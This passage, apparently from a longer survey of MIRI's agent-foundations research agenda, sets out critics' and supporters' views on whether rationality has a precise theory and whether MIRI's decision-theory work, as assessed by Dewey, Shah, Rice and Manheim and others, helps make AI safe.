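He preferred the alternative of training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. A very harmful decision would then have to result from a series of steps, each of which people had endorsed. The system could also learn to check with people in unfamiliar situations. He thought there was about a 75% chance that this or other research was more promising than MIRI's, though he admitted that a system much more capable than people might be harder to align this way.

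Soares replied that AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas that researchers already used. He considered the work of Shannon, Alan Turing and Thomas Bayes a better guide to what basic theory can do. He compared the mistakes he feared to a decision made in the early 1970s about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which seemed minor but has caused security flaws ever since. The example shows that a small early choice can do lasting damage, but it gives less reason to think that a theory of ideal reasoning would have prevented the damage.

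Despite his estimate, Dewey wanted some of this research to continue, because few other people were likely to do it. He thought MIRI was about the right size to find out whether the work was more useful than it seemed.

### Is there a precise theory of rationality?

Dewey's doubts about axioms are part of a wider dispute over whether good reasoning has a simple theory. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, called the belief that it does "realism about rationality". Friedenbach's objection to the chess argument raised the same issue in 2014.

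Rice and Manheim separated four arguments for MIRI's work, which require different amounts of precision:

| Argument | What the research has to provide |
|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some useful knowledge for AI safety |
| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts, even without a finished theory |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one system that people understand |
| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict roughly what any advanced system will do |

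They called a theory *precise* if people can build at least two further levels of theory or engineering on it. In their example from economics, a precise theory would lead from individual preferences to markets and from there to inflation and recessions. An imprecise theory is useful where it directly applies but is too loose to build on in this way.

Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety, expected that MIRI's theories would always be imprecise. A theory of ideal agents has to be approximated in several steps before it can help with a real system, and each approximation may leave out something important. Rice and Manheim attribute a similar view to Christiano, who thought there were reasons to expect the details of good reasoning to be "messy".

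Supporters of MIRI have compared an ideal reasoner to a Carnot engine, an imaginary heat engine that engineers use to work out the maximum efficiency of real ones. Shah was unsure whether intelligence had any such ideal. Even if it did, he doubted that researchers would find it, understand it and use it to improve machine learning before others built powerful AI.

He also argued that updateless decision theory and logical induction have little to do with understanding AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Daniel Filan, another safety researcher, agreed but replied that older theories of probability, games and decisions had a lot to do with knowing how to build such programs. Filan's reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks theories of ideal agents are never useful, but it leaves open whether MIRI's additions to those theories would be useful, and soon enough.

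Shah found it plausible that people would eventually need MIRI's kind of understanding to align systems much more capable than themselves. But he suggested that somewhat less capable systems, aligned by ordinary machine-learning methods, could help solve the problem first. That contradicts the agenda's criterion that people could not safely delegate these topics, and the disagreement is as much about safety as about rationality.

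Not all MIRI researchers held the view these critics attacked. In 2018 Demski denied that there was "a true rationality out there in the world", or a true decision theory. He worked on the subject because he was confused about it, and thought safety work was fairly hopeless while people remained so confused. But in 2020 he expected that people would eventually be able to build agents "from the ground up", which requires a more exact theory.

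Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had made the argument from prediction, although some critics seemed to assume that MIRI relied on it. Wentworth, who was outside MIRI, accepted the argument. He compared the theory he wanted to statistical mechanics, which in principle adds nothing to quantum mechanics but lets physicists predict things they could never calculate particle by particle.

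If reasoning has no simple ideal, that weakens the case for work on decision theory, logical uncertainty and naturalized induction more than the case for ontology identification, because the first three are searches for an ideal standard. Ontology identification is the problem of working out what the parts of a model represent, and people who want to give a messy system a goal about diamonds need to solve it however the system reasons. Someone who doubted that reasoning has a simple ideal could therefore reasonably have asked MIRI for more work on ontology identification.

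### Doubts about decision theory in particular

Few of these critics discussed how MIRI divided its time among the four problems. Those who doubted all four usually wanted MIRI to study machine learning or to leave the field to people who did. Their objections would apply even if MIRI had worked equally on each problem.

Dewey distinguished decision theory from the rest, mostly in its favour. He was "pretty sure" that MIRI had made a very significant advance in philosophical decision theory. He based this mainly on conversations with a very small number of philosophers who had seriously evaluated the work. Few others supported it publicly, which he blamed on social barriers and poor communication. He was less willing to explain AI researchers' lack of interest this way, because they had taken up other MIRI topics, such as corrigibility and value learning.

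Good philosophy may still contribute little to making AI safe. Dewey gave logical uncertainty and "benign universal priors" as examples of parts of the agenda that might prove necessary even for his preferred approach. The second concerns how an agent should weigh possible worlds when other intelligent agents may be simulating it. He put it under the same heading as naturalized induction, so his examples included a problem close to world-models but not decision theory.

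Academic opinion was less favourable than Dewey's informants suggested. Bensinger acknowledged in 2016 that no leading decision theorist had publicly endorsed MIRI's work in any significant way. The philosopher Hilary Greaves later said it was unclear exactly what timeless, updateless and functional decision theory were, since nobody had written them up as rigorously as the causal and evidential theories. Her complaint about exposition partly supports Dewey's explanation. Some philosophers also rejected functional decision theory's answers.

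Open Philanthropy published the opinion of an adviser who questioned the order in which MIRI connected the topics. The adviser thought better counterfactual reasoning would help with logical uncertainty, but that progress on logical uncertainty would not help with counterfactual reasoning. Soares answered that an agent facing a copy of itself has to assign probabilities to both "my function outputs cooperate" and "my function outputs defect", although one of them is logically impossible. His example shows that the topics are connected, but the disappointing attempts to combine logical induction with updateless decision theory are some evidence for the adviser's view. If the adviser was right, the case for starting with decision theory was stronger than the agenda made it.

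A reader of MIRI's work objected that decision theory is the wrong tool once other agents respond to how an agent chooses. On this view, treating a choice as free is convenient in ordinary life because the world rarely reacts to the method behind it. Someone designing a program that others can predict should instead analyse what the whole group of programs will do, and need not ask which action is rational. MIRI's researchers had done roughly this with FairBots. This approach doesn't solve the five-and-ten problem, though, because a program that compares its own options still needs some account of the ones it won't take.

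Wei Dai, whose updateless theory had done much to make decision theory seem tractable, had stopped working on the subject by 2012, two years before MIRI made it one of its main topics. One of his reasons, according to Rice and Manheim, was that such research might help people build more capable AI before they knew how to align it. The agenda's "focused" criterion was supposed to address this worry. Dai still thought that decision theory could help researchers understand how AI systems might fail.
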